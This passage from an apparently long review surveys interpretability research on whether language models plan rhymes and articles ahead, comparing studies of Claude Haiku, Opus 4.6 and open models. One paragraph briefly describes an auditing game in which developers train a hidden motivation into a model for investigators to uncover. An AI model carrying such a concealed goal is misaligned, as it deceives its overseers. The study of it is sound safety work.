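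The broadest test used a random sample of 25 poems. The researchers injected features for "rabbit" and "green", and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. If they tried both words in every poem, that would be 35 successes in 50 attempts.

Some of the new lines led up to their endings well. After a first line about moonlight, the "rabbit" injection produced "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." In a poem about books, it produced a line about pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit". Other endings seemed forced, such as in a poem about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". The 70% figure measures only how often the ending appeared, regardless of whether the rest of the line prepared for it. One of the successes listed for "rabbit" ended in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

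In these 25 poems, the researchers supplied the planned word themselves. The experiment shows that Haiku can often use a word represented at the line break, but it doesn't show how often Haiku would represent one there on its own. They found the model's own planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, either the transcoder had no feature for the planned word or the model had not planned one.

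### Whether "rabbit" and "habit" amount to search

In the carrot couplet, the line break contains information about a later word, and changing that information changes both the last word and the words leading up to it. This meets Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for forward and backward planning. It also contradicts the next-token-only reading, at least for this couplet. Even if the "rabbit" features help the model choose "His" right after the line break, the model still uses a representation of a later word to choose an earlier one.

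The evidence that the model plans the last word is stronger than the evidence that this plan shapes the words before it. The position test and the 25-poem test both measured the ending. The evidence for the middle of the line is mainly the graph for "like" and the lines the model rewrote after an intervention. Those lines are convincing for this couplet, but the researchers did not score how well the middle of each line suited its new ending across the larger sample.

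Lindsey and colleagues go further and describe the model as "considering multiple alternatives". They regard this as a sign of planning because the model represents more than one possible ending, and suppressing one leads the model to use another. This would be search if the model also weighed the alternatives against each other.

A process simpler than search could produce the same results. The sound of "grab it" might activate every common word that rhymes with it, and the model might then use the most active one. With "rabbit" suppressed, that would be "habit". In ordinary next-token prediction, removing the most likely token also makes the second most likely one the top choice, and few people would call that search.

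Search would require the network to represent something about where each candidate leads, such as how well a line ending in "habit" could follow a line about a carrot, and to choose on that basis. The researchers describe a path from the rhyme sound to the candidates and then to the output, with no step that evaluates the candidates.

The model might still rank its candidates by topic, with "carrot" strengthening "rabbit" over "habit". One could test this with a first line about smoking that also ends in "grab it". If the "habit" features became the stronger ones at the line break, that would show that the model compares candidates for relevance before it begins the line, but not that it examines the possible lines themselves. The present evidence shows only that the model represents "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings, which is not enough to call the process search.

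### How far one couplet generalises

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs. Their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they selected the published examples from these successes, which they warn makes the sample biased.

This is a serious objection to any claim about how often language models plan, but a much weaker one to the claim that a language model can plan, since one well-tested case is enough to show that. The closest thing to a measure of how often planning occurs is the finding that about half of the poems had planned-word features, and it applies only to short rhyming poems in one model.

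Haiku is also a closed model, so outside researchers cannot inspect its hidden states or repeat the experiments. They can test the method on open models, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire applied the method to a task in which GPT-2 has to produce a larger number than one it has read. An earlier study had already worked out how GPT-2 does this. Goodfire concluded that its results supported the method, but saw hints that different kinds of transcoder break the same computation into different parts.

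Replicating the method does not by itself replicate the couplet result. The evidence on rhyme in open models is mixed, and Ma and Rui found only one model, Gemma 3 27B, that relied on the line break.

### Missing features and unexplained attention

A reconstruction error of 21.7% means the transcoder leaves out a substantial part of what Haiku's layers do. In one extreme case, Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a scrambled request for malicious software. The graph at the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so they could not trace why the model refused.

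Missing features would probably make planning in the poems look rarer than it is, since researchers would miss a plan that had no matching feature. They could also hide improvisation. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel in almost every prompt they studied, so Haiku might represent "rabbit" at the line break and also have a separate path at "starving" that makes the same word more likely because of its sound and meaning. The interventions show that the early representation affects the ending, but not that it is the only cause.

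Attention is a larger gap. The graph takes the attention patterns from the original model as given, so it can show that information moved from one position to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends in "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused the model to correctly predict "Sally" again, but not how the model located the word that had followed the earlier "Aunt".

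The couplet's graph also doesn't explain how attention helps the network tell that it should write the ending stored at the line break when it reaches "starving", but not at "His". The account of the planning mechanism is therefore incomplete, but the result that changing what is stored at the line break changes the line still holds. Researchers have begun to fill this gap for open models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, now supports graphs with readable attention units for Qwen3-1.7B, using a method from the group OpenMOSS.

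### Labels and skipped steps

People label a feature by reading examples of text where it is active, and their labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several features for adding two-digit numbers. They could later check each of these features against every possible sum. For example, they thought a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was a feature for any sum ending in 5. Labels for features that respond to ordinary prose are harder to check.

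The "rabbit" label is fairly safe, because raising the feature makes the model write about rabbits and lowering it removes rabbits from its output. The label "comparison features" depends more on judgement. People also decide which features to group together, and a different grouping could suggest a different interpretation of the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that reduces this manual work. This could make the groups easier to reproduce, but researchers would still have to test whether the groups matched real parts of the computation.

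The most direct published criticism concerns the transcoder itself. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that a transcoder can reproduce a network's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how it computes them. The longer version on the discussion site LessWrong demonstrates this with a tiny network whose workings the researchers set by hand. The network receives four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each either 1 or −1. Its first layer checks whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*. Its second layer combines these results to determine whether both pairs differ.

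The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly but used no features from the second layer. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table, mapping the inputs directly to the final answer. A graph based on this transcoder would show a single step, even though the network computes the answer in two.

The training penalty favors such shortcuts. Once an early feature is active, using it in later layers adds little to the penalty, while activating another feature there adds more. In GPT-2, the researchers found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Transcoders that imitated each layer separately had no such imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, the graphs from a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of the influence on the output to the first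 two layers.

One commenter thought that the main case study from a real model, which involved the text of a software licence, might only show that the transcoder had missed a feature in that instance. The researchers replied that the training penalty makes such omissions systematic. They acknowledge that their evidence from real models is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits in those models.

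For the couplet, this criticism casts doubt on the order and number of steps between the rhyme sound and "rabbit". It casts less doubt on the claim that the plan exists at the line break, because the shortcuts skip layers within one token position, and a feature at the line break can only read the hidden state there. But skipped steps do matter for whether Haiku searched. If it evaluated "rabbit" and "habit" over several layers, a cross-layer transcoder might compress the evaluation into a single step, so the lack of an evaluating step in the graph is only weak evidence that no evaluation took place.

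An alternative is to trace influences between the model's own neurons, which would remove the risk that the graph reflects the transcoder instead of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with learned features. However, Ameisen and colleagues found neurons considerably harder to interpret than transcoder features in their own comparisons. Tracing the couplet through Haiku's neurons would help show which of the reported steps depend on the transcoder.

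### Steering beyond normal strengths

Setting a feature to zero was often not enough to change a model's output, so Ameisen and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its original value. When they injected an inactive feature, they often made it much stronger than it normally gets. Pushing features this far outside their usual range might make the model produce a word without revealing how it usually chooses one.

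The researchers suspect that large pushes are necessary because each intervention captures only part of a mechanism. When they studied how a model completes an acronym, for example, suppressing a group of only one feature had a minor effect at the usual strength but a clear effect at five times that strength. Other features may do the same job as the one they change, and a stronger push makes up for leaving those features alone.

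The poems offer some support for this reply. Strong steering alone could easily have produced a broken line ending in "rabbit", but many of the lines were coherent and led up to the new word. The effect of steering also depends on more than its strength. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner present preliminary results in which a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering it will change the model's behaviour. Still, neither point shows that the "rabbit" feature at its natural strength is enough to produce the original line.

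A later experiment on Haiku answers the objection more directly, using a method that needs no transcoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a hidden state in words, and another to reconstruct the hidden state from that description. A better reconstruction implies that the description captured more of the hidden state.

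They took the description of the hidden state at the carrot couplet's line break and changed its references from rabbits to mice. They then converted the edited text back into a hidden state, scaled it to the length of the original vector, and replaced the original with it. Haiku consistently ended the couplet with "mouse". The experiment worked at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning mechanism.

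The new vector was no longer than the old one, so an overly strong intervention cannot easily explain the result. The replacement could still have been unusual in other ways, because it came from a text description rather than a real run of the model. But evidence from two methods with different weaknesses indicates that the line break influences how Haiku ends this couplet.

### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

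Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the couplet to Claude Opus 4.6, a larger, newer model. Their description of its hidden state at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. By itself, this is weak evidence of a plan. The model that wrote the description started as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it could have worked out a plausible ending from traces of "carrot" and "grab it", even if the original model had not yet done so.

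These descriptions also contain made-up details. The one for the couplet mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises readers to look for recurring themes and check them with other methods.

When Anthropic published the original couplet study, a commenter on the Alignment Forum hoped to see circuit tracing tested on problems whose answers researchers could check independently. One such problem is an auditing game, in which developers train a hidden motivation into a model and an investigator tries to find it. Anthropic has since tested the descriptions this way. Investigators who used them found the hidden motivation in a version of Haiku 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for investigators using other tools. The descriptions therefore contain some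 information about a model's internals, but this test did not involve attribution graphs or poetry.

To test whether Opus 4.6 used its apparent plan, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the same edit from rabbits to mice, and also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They calculated the difference between the hidden states reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions, then added it at the line break. Once the added vector was at least half as long as the hidden state, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common final words, appearing about equally often.

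Changing carrots to cheese may have shifted the whole topic toward mice. That would explain "mouse" without a planned word, but it doesn't explain "house" well, since "house" has no special connection with cheese. The appearance of both words suggests that Opus 4.6 also represents a few candidate endings at the line break.

The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the hidden state outright, which had worked consistently in Haiku, did not change the ending in Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

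The successful lines also provide little evidence about backward planning. In one, Opus 4.6 wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", where the original had a starving rabbit. Only the adjective and the animal changed, and "ferocious" doesn't lead up to "mouse" any better than "starving" would.

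## Rhyme planning tested in open models

Three studies from 2026 looked for rhyme planning in open models, whose weights are public, and reached seemingly incompatible conclusions. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal and report it in models with as few as 1 billion weights. Hanna and Ameisen found that even the larger models they tested seldom planned far ahead. Ma and Rui found that only one of 14 models relied on rhyme information at the line break. All three studies included models from the Qwen3 family, so the disagreement doesn't come only from testing different models.

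### Steering 23 models from one rhyme to another

Maar and colleagues tested models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 32 billion weights. They defined ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines per family to calculate steering vectors and kept the other 20 for testing. To steer from one family to another, they added a vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. They sampled 50 couplets for each test line. For each model and pair of families, they used the layer and position that worked best.

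Steering at the last word worked in every model. Most produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed correctly without steering. Only the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B fell well short of their unsteered rate, and they were already the worst at rhyming.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the steering procedure on three small models and objected to comparing its effects across model families. The steering vector had a length of 4 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying both by 1.5 changed the hidden states by very different amounts. Steering lowered the rhyme rate from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. Raw lengths can exaggerate the problem, because hidden states also differ in length between models, and the relevant measure is the size of the change relative to the hidden state. Still,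 differences in steering success between families are weaker evidence than differences within one family.

Maar and colleagues added a regeneration test to check whether the planned rhyme affects the words before it, since a changed ending alone is not evidence of that. After a first line ending in "brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", then have the model continue from "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model still produces "-ick" words unusually often without "brick" to rhyme with, the remaining words must lead toward that rhyme.

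Some rhyme families would come up by chance because they include many common words, as "-ight" does. The researchers estimated the chance level from how often the regenerated words belonged to families other than the one the line was written for. Every model produced words from the intended family more often than chance. For lines written under steering, the models regenerated words from the new family about as often as they regenerated words from the original family for ordinary lines.

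### Changing the plan or changing the cue

The high success rate at the last word looks like strong evidence of planning, but a model that improvised its rhymes would produce it too. Let *c* be the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, *m* the words in the middle of the second line and *r* its last word. For a given topic, a model that improvises writes the middle without regard to the rhyme:

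P(m, r | c) = P(m) × P(r | m, c)

A model that plans first settles on a goal *g*, which might be a word or a family of rhymes, and uses it for both the middle and the end:

P(m, r | c) = Σ P(g | c) × P(m | g) × P(r | m, g), summed over the possible goals

In both equations, the last word depends on *c*. Steering the state at "brick" toward the "-ain" family resembles editing the prompt so that the first line ends in "pain", and either model would then rhyme with "pain". Even a perfect success rate at the last word therefore can't distinguish the two models.

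The equations differ in the middle of the line, where an improvising model's words don't depend on *c*. Once the first line is removed, those words contain no information about the rhyme, so regeneration should fall to chance. The regeneration results are therefore much better evidence of planning than the steering success rates.

However, an improvising model could also pass the regeneration test by staying on topic. Many "-ight" words concern light and darkness, so first lines that end in them probably do too. If the model then wrote a second line about light, "light" would be easy to regenerate. Steering doesn't remove this problem, because a vector averaged over 85 such lines may contain their subject as well as their sound. In one example, steering from "-ing" to "-ight" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words "bathed in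 a golden" prepare for "light", but a shift of topic toward light could have produced them without a planned ending.

A cleaner test would use pairs of first lines that differ in sound but have nearly the same meaning. Ma and Rui used such pairs in their patching experiments, including "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear", but they measured only the rhyme at the end. If regeneration recovered the right rhyme from second lines written after each version, topic could hardly explain the result.

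Another experiment by Maar and colleagues avoids the cue problem by keeping the rhyme sound fixed. They gave two models a first line ending in "tight" and steered at the line break toward either "night" or "light", which both rhyme with it. Steering changed a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, less than steering between rhyme families did. The steering vectors came from first lines that strongly suggested one of the two words, so they may again have contained a topic, such as darkness. The researchers suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models. In Haiku, by comparison, injecting a word at the line break could produce an ending that didn't rhyme.

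### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

Maar and colleagues found more direct evidence, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, that rhyme information affects words before the last one in a line. They steered the model at the line break, in layer 27, and looked for points around the middle of the second line where steering strongly changed the next word. In the couplet about the brick house, the model had written "And stood for years, enduring". It favoured continuing with "every trick" without steering and "sun and rain" when steered toward "-ain".

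The researchers then ran the model without steering, but replaced the outputs of two attention heads at the latest token with their outputs from the steered run. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the first words of the two continuations, with a positive gap favouring the steered one. The gap was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. Replacing the two heads alone gave 4.61, so they recovered

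(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 89%

of the effect. Across four couplets, the two heads recovered between 59% and 93%, although in one of the four the original continuation stayed ahead. Later multi-layer perceptron layers turned the information from the heads into predictions of particular words.

The model chooses between "every" and "sun" before it writes either rhyme, so the rhyme information is already affecting the line at that point. This contradicts the idea that the model uses the rhyme information only when it reaches the last word. The four examples show that the mechanism exists but not how often it matters, because they come from one model and the researchers picked points where steering had a large effect. The heads usually made a real difference only toward the end of the second line.

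A learned feature in the same model responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the line break after a first line ending in one of them. It doesn't respond to the line break after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. The model therefore seems to represent at least the sound of the rhyme at the first line break, but the feature isn't evidence that it has chosen "light" over "night" there. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B showed no special response to line breaks, which is consistent with steering having failed at that position in Llama models.

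### Looking back near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights produce rhymes. They had Qwen3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so that the models could not complete the couplets from memory. The 14B model finished about 60% of them with an exact rhyme and about 80% with at least a matching vowel, as in "craze" and "page".

The researchers built attribution graphs for up to 100 couplets that each model had rhymed successfully. A common circuit appeared in the larger models. In one example, the model follows "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It shows little sign of planning at the start of the second line. About halfway through, features that respond near the end of a line of verse become active. They cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line, which other features mark,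 and this attention brings the "-ayed" sound forward. Rhyme features then stay active until the model writes "laid".

Interventions supported this account. Raising the features for being near the end of a line made models above 0.6B parameters rhyme more than two words early, and sometimes more than once, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". On couplets the larger models had previously all rhymed correctly, lowering those features cut their rhyming accuracy to below 20% without making the text less fluent. Lowering the features that mark the end of the first line had a similar effect. Redirecting five attention heads away from the end of the first line also reduced rhyming, but by less.

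This circuit is much closer to improvisation than to the process reported in Haiku, because the model retrieves the sound late and often without selecting a particular ending. But it may retrieve the sound a few words before the rhyme, so the sound could influence those words.

To test whether the rhyme features at the end of the first line affect the second, the researchers suppressed them and injected features for a different sound from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme. Steering also changed the middle of the line in these two models, and the steered line diverged from the original sooner than it did when the researchers only sampled at random instead of always taking the most probable token. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, steering changed the middle no more than random sampling did.

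Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the new middle words suited the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, then had the models complete each line while steering toward the new rhyme. If the steered words had prepared for that rhyme, the models should have produced it more often when completing the steered line. They produced it about equally often for both lines, although the larger models showed a slight trend in the expected direction.

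With steering switched off, the models produced the original rhyme nearly every time from the original words and about 60% of the time from the steered ones. The experiment included only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully, and the model always chose its most probable token, so giving it the original words mostly reproduced a known success. The fall to 60% may therefore reflect only the loss of that advantage, and not any preparation for the original rhyme in the original words.

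### Why the two tests of the middle words disagree

Maar and colleagues also studied Qwen3 models and report that the middle words lead toward the rhyme in these models too. Their results may differ from Hanna and Ameisen's because the two experiments were not equally sensitive. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model toward the new rhyme while it chose its last word. That steering may have been strong enough to hide a small contribution from the middle words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the middle words were the only remaining source of information about the rhyme.

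The two kinds of steering may also have changed different things. Hanna and Ameisen selected features that respond to a sound shared by many short pieces of words and excluded features for single words, so their features probably carry little meaning. The vectors of Maar and colleagues come from whole hidden states and may include the subject of the lines. If topic produced much of the success in the regeneration test, the middle words should prepare for a new rhyme when steering adds a topic along with the sound, but not when it adds only the sound. The results of the two studies fit this pattern, but neither study varied topic and sound separately.

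Hanna and Ameisen's method for finding rhyme features misses many of them, which makes their negative result less certain. The missed features could have kept the original rhyme active and weakened any preparation for the new one. Repeating the regeneration test with the features they used would show how much the conclusion depends on the intervention.

### Preparing for a short phrase

Hanna and Ameisen found signs of planning over a shorter distance in a minority of couplets. Some circuits in the 14B model included a feature for a specific word that was active before the model wrote it. For example, a "night" feature was active before the phrase "in the night". Such a feature could help the model choose "in the" to precede "night", without affecting the rest of the line.

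The researchers raised these features while models continued short fragments of children's stories, where no rhyme was due. In one story, the model originally wrote that a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it". When they raised the "night" feature, she "saw a cat in the night" instead. Raising a "dream" feature often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". In these phrases, the earlier words make the last word more likely than a random word would, and the tendency to write such lead-ins grew with model size.

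They also counted how often steering produced the target word in a coherent sentence whose earlier words had changed to fit it. Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs met all these conditions, and the result depended heavily on steering strength. The experiment shows that some features can shape a short phrase when steered strongly, but it doesn't establish that the models normally use them this way when writing verse. Hanna and Ameisen call for more study of these features' role.

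Short-range planning of this kind would also help explain the regeneration results. The test removes only the last word, so a line passes if the rhyme influenced the phrase just before that word. The model need not have chosen the ending at the line break, or used it when generating the first half of the line.

### Rhyme information at the line break

Ma and Rui studied where models use rhyme information. They decoded the coming rhyme from the line break in several models, then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on that information, with five pairs of prompts and 20 samples per pair.

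A successful patch in the "fright" and "fear" pair turned the second line into "and hoped that someone would appear". The researchers had included the first three words in the prompt, so a patch at the line break could not work simply by changing the first word of the line and letting the rest follow from it. But the experiment measured only whether the final word rhymed with "fear", so it did not test backward planning.

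In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word of the first line worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break became effective at about the same depth and redirected 63% of the rhymes at layer 33. Ma and Rui interpret this as a handoff, in which attention moves the rhyme information to the line break and later tokens read it from there. The 63% is imprecise because there were only five pairs (95% confidence interval: 48% to 78%).

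No other model behaved this way. Replacing the hidden state at all layers at once gives the simplest comparison:

| Model | Rhymes redirected at the last word | Rhymes redirected at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

In the 13 models other than Gemma 3 27B, patching the line break never redirected more than 7% of rhymes. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B had readable rhyme information at the line break, but their rhymes didn't depend on it. A steering experiment with far more prompts showed the same pattern, and steering at the line break in Gemma 3 27B succeeded 85% to 95% of the time across layers 30 to 40.

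Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 account for most of the effect. Replacing any one of them had no measurable effect, but replacing all five together at the line break redirected 46% of rhymes. In a stricter test, Ma and Rui changed only the information that these heads took from the last word of the first line. This redirected 57% of rhymes, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state at layer 33. Random sets of heads had no effect.

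The heads read from the rhyme word, and three of them gave it at least 95% of their attention, so the state at the line break could again hold either a rhyme cue or a planned word. The heads may copy only the sound of "fright" to the line break, where the model could use it later to improvise a rhyme. Or they may pass on candidate endings such as "night", since by layer 28 the network has already done a lot of processing at the rhyme word. Patching the whole state changes the rhyme in either case, so it can't distinguish the two. The night and light experiment is more informative because it suggests that the state at the line break in Gemma 3 27B can influence which of two rhyming words the model produces.

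Gemma 3 27B doesn't depend entirely on the line break, though. Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to the rhyme word, the line break or both. The model still rhymed well with one of them blocked, but not with both blocked. The words in the middle of the line led up to the rhyme best when neither was blocked. The two studies are compatible if the model stores the rhyme in both places, normally relies more on the line break, and uses the rhyme word when the line break is unavailable.

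Jacopin looked for the same effect in Gemma 2 2B with pairs of four-line poems. The first three lines of each pair were identical except for the last word of the third line. When Jacopin replaced the hidden state at the following line break, at every layer, 11 of 1,260 fourth lines matched the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. The difference was not statistically significant. The states differed between the two poems, so the line break contained some information about the preceding word, but the rhyme evidently didn't depend on it.

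Another of Jacopin's experiments shows why strongly injecting a feature at the line break may not test planning at all. Injecting a feature for "around" in Gemma 2 2B made "around" the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples. The number of lines ending in a rhyme for "around" rose from 21 to 38, but some of those lines repeated "around" itself. Among lines without the word, the number fell from 17 to 0. The feature had promoted the next word, not a later one. Jacopin warns that these models are much smaller than Haiku and that features found in this way may miss a plan, and so describes planning at the line break as "not recovered" instead of refuted.

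### The carrot couplet in Gemma 2 2B

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues had already questioned whether small models plan their rhymes. They gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

The researchers looked for a feature that pointed toward a word the model had not yet written. They counted a feature as planning only if suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one word in between, and removed the later word. No feature met these conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last position. Other features in the circuit responded to sounds such as "et" and to phrases of compulsion such as "had to grab". The model seems to have combined the sound and the theme at the end of the line, which is how Anthropic had expected Haiku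 to improvise. The result also reads like improvisation, since "habit" is an odd word for a carrot.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that planning is not universal. Their evidence on rhyme comes from one couplet, and their criteria require a feature for the specific rhyming word. A model that represented only a rhyme sound, and used it to generate the middle of the line, would fail their test but could satisfy the definition used by Maar and colleagues.

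### Differences in definitions and in findings

| Study | Models | Position changed | Test of backward planning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models from four families, 1B to 32B | Last word of the first line, or the line break | Regenerate the last word without the first line | Planning in every model, weaker in small ones |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line | Compare how often original and steered lines reach the new rhyme | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
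| Ma and Rui | 14 models from three families, 0.6B to 70B | Last word of the first line, or the line break | None | Only Gemma 3 27B relies on the line break |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Tokens before the rhyme | Suppress features for the later word and check the words between | Improvisation |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Mainly the line break | None | No sign of a plan at the line break |

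For Llama 3 models, the conflict depends largely on definitions. Intervening at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme, but intervening at the line break does not. Maar and colleagues describe this as a plan located at the last word, while Ma and Rui, who observed nearly the same thing, describe it as the model continuing to draw on the rhyme word. Calling it a plan requires evidence that the rhyme affects the words leading up to it, and for Llama models that evidence comes almost entirely from regeneration.

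The studies also define a planning goal differently. Hanna and Ameisen require a specific word or concept, and by that definition the open models show little planning across a whole line. Maar and colleagues use a broader definition, which counts a slight preference for mid-line words that suit an "-ight" rhyme as planning, even if the model hasn't chosen between "night" and "light".

Findings on the role of the line break agree well. Maar and colleagues found strong steering effects at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui confirmed the result for Gemma 3 27B and, like Maar and colleagues, found no substantial effect in Llama, Qwen3 or smaller Gemma 3 models. Jacopin also found none in Gemma 2 2B. Ma and Rui did not include Gemma 2 9B, so it still needs an independent test.

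Definitions can't resolve the disagreement about the middle of the line in Qwen3. Maar and colleagues found that the middle words made the intended rhyme more likely, whereas Hanna and Ameisen found that words written under steering did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. There is strong evidence, such as the two heads in Gemma 2 9B, that open models use the rhyme before the end of the line in at least some cases. There is much less evidence that they choose a specific ending at the line break and build the whole line toward it, as Haiku seems to have done with "rabbit".

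### Scale, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Larger models did better on most measures of planning in these studies. They rhymed more often, steering changed their rhymes more reliably, and the words in the middle of their lines adapted more to the rhyme. Part of this trend reflects better rhyming in general, since a model that rarely rhymes can't switch reliably to a new rhyme. When Maar and colleagues considered only cases in which a model rhymed reliably, their measures were less closely correlated. Models that used the rhyme earlier in the line did not necessarily rhyme better, and some wrote the rhyming word before the line's natural end.

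Size doesn't explain reliance on the line break. Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B, showed no sign of it. Differences in tokenization can't fully explain it either. Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine a comma and the following line break into one token, while Gemma 3 keeps them separate. But the smaller Gemma 3 models also keep them separate, and their rhymes didn't depend on the line break. Something else in the design or training of Gemma 3 27B must matter, but Ma and Rui don't identify it.

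Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, generally rhymed better than their base versions and scored higher on the planning measures of Maar and colleagues, who suggest that this training may strengthen planning. The training may also make a model more likely to treat "A rhyming couplet:" as a request to rhyme, which would raise the same scores without adding an ability to plan. On programming problems, Nainani and colleagues found that instruction tuning refined planning already present in the base model.

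Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning might do more than teacher forcing to make models plan. Under teacher forcing, a model predicts each word from the training text that precedes it, so it never has to finish a line whose middle it wrote badly. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it has written itself. A line that leaves no sensible rhyme would then earn a lower reward, and training could adjust the earlier choices that led to it. Hanna and Ameisen did not test this idea, and comparing instruction-tuned models with base models can't settle it, because instruction tuning often combines reinforcement learning with training on written examples. A direct test would train one model by reinforcement learning on its own couplets and measure, before and after, whether its middle words made the rhyme easier to reach.

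## Choosing earlier words to fit a later one outside poetry

Choosing between "a" and "an" is about the smallest case of backward planning in English. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" has to continue with "an" if the word after that will be "accountant". Only one earlier word depends on the later one, and it has only two forms, so this case is much easier to check than the middle of a line of verse.

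Even a perfect next-token predictor has to take the noun into account here. If the next word must be "a" or "an" and a noun follows it directly, the correct probability of "an" is

P(an) = Σ P(w), summed over the nouns *w* that begin with a vowel sound

If the noun will be "accountant" with probability 0.6, "auditor" with 0.1 and "bookkeeper" with 0.3, a network should give "an" a probability of 0.7. It could do this by representing the likely nouns and using them to predict the article. It could also have learned that "an" tends to follow descriptions of financial work, without representing any noun.

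### "An" before "accountant" in Qwen3 models

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models 458 descriptions of professions and everyday objects. The correct article was "a" for 353 of them and "an" for 105, so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The researchers therefore measured recall separately for each article, meaning how often the model wrote that article when it was the correct one.

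Recall of "a" was above 0.8 in every model, but the 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a". Recall of "an" rose through the 4B and 8B models and passed 0.8 only at 14B. The small models could often produce the right noun when given the right article, so an inability to produce the noun does not fully explain their failure to choose "an".

In the 14B model's attribution graphs, features for "accountant" are active at "is", before the article, and feed into features that promote "an". The same features seem to represent the word in any context, not only when the model is about to write it.

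To test whether these features matter, the researchers set them to zero where the model had been right and raised them to five times their usual strength where it had been wrong. Removing them made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect where the correct article was "a". As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen active features, and found that removing those occasionally did harm but boosting them did not help.

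The difference between the articles makes sense if "a" is the default. A model with no information about the noun should write "a", because far more English nouns take it. Removing the "accountant" or "bookkeeper" features returns the model to that default, which is wrong only before "accountant". A correct "a" is therefore very weak evidence of planning.

Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so the noun could already influence their choice of article. They had far fewer active features for the noun when they failed on "an" than when they succeeded.

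### Simpler explanations of the article

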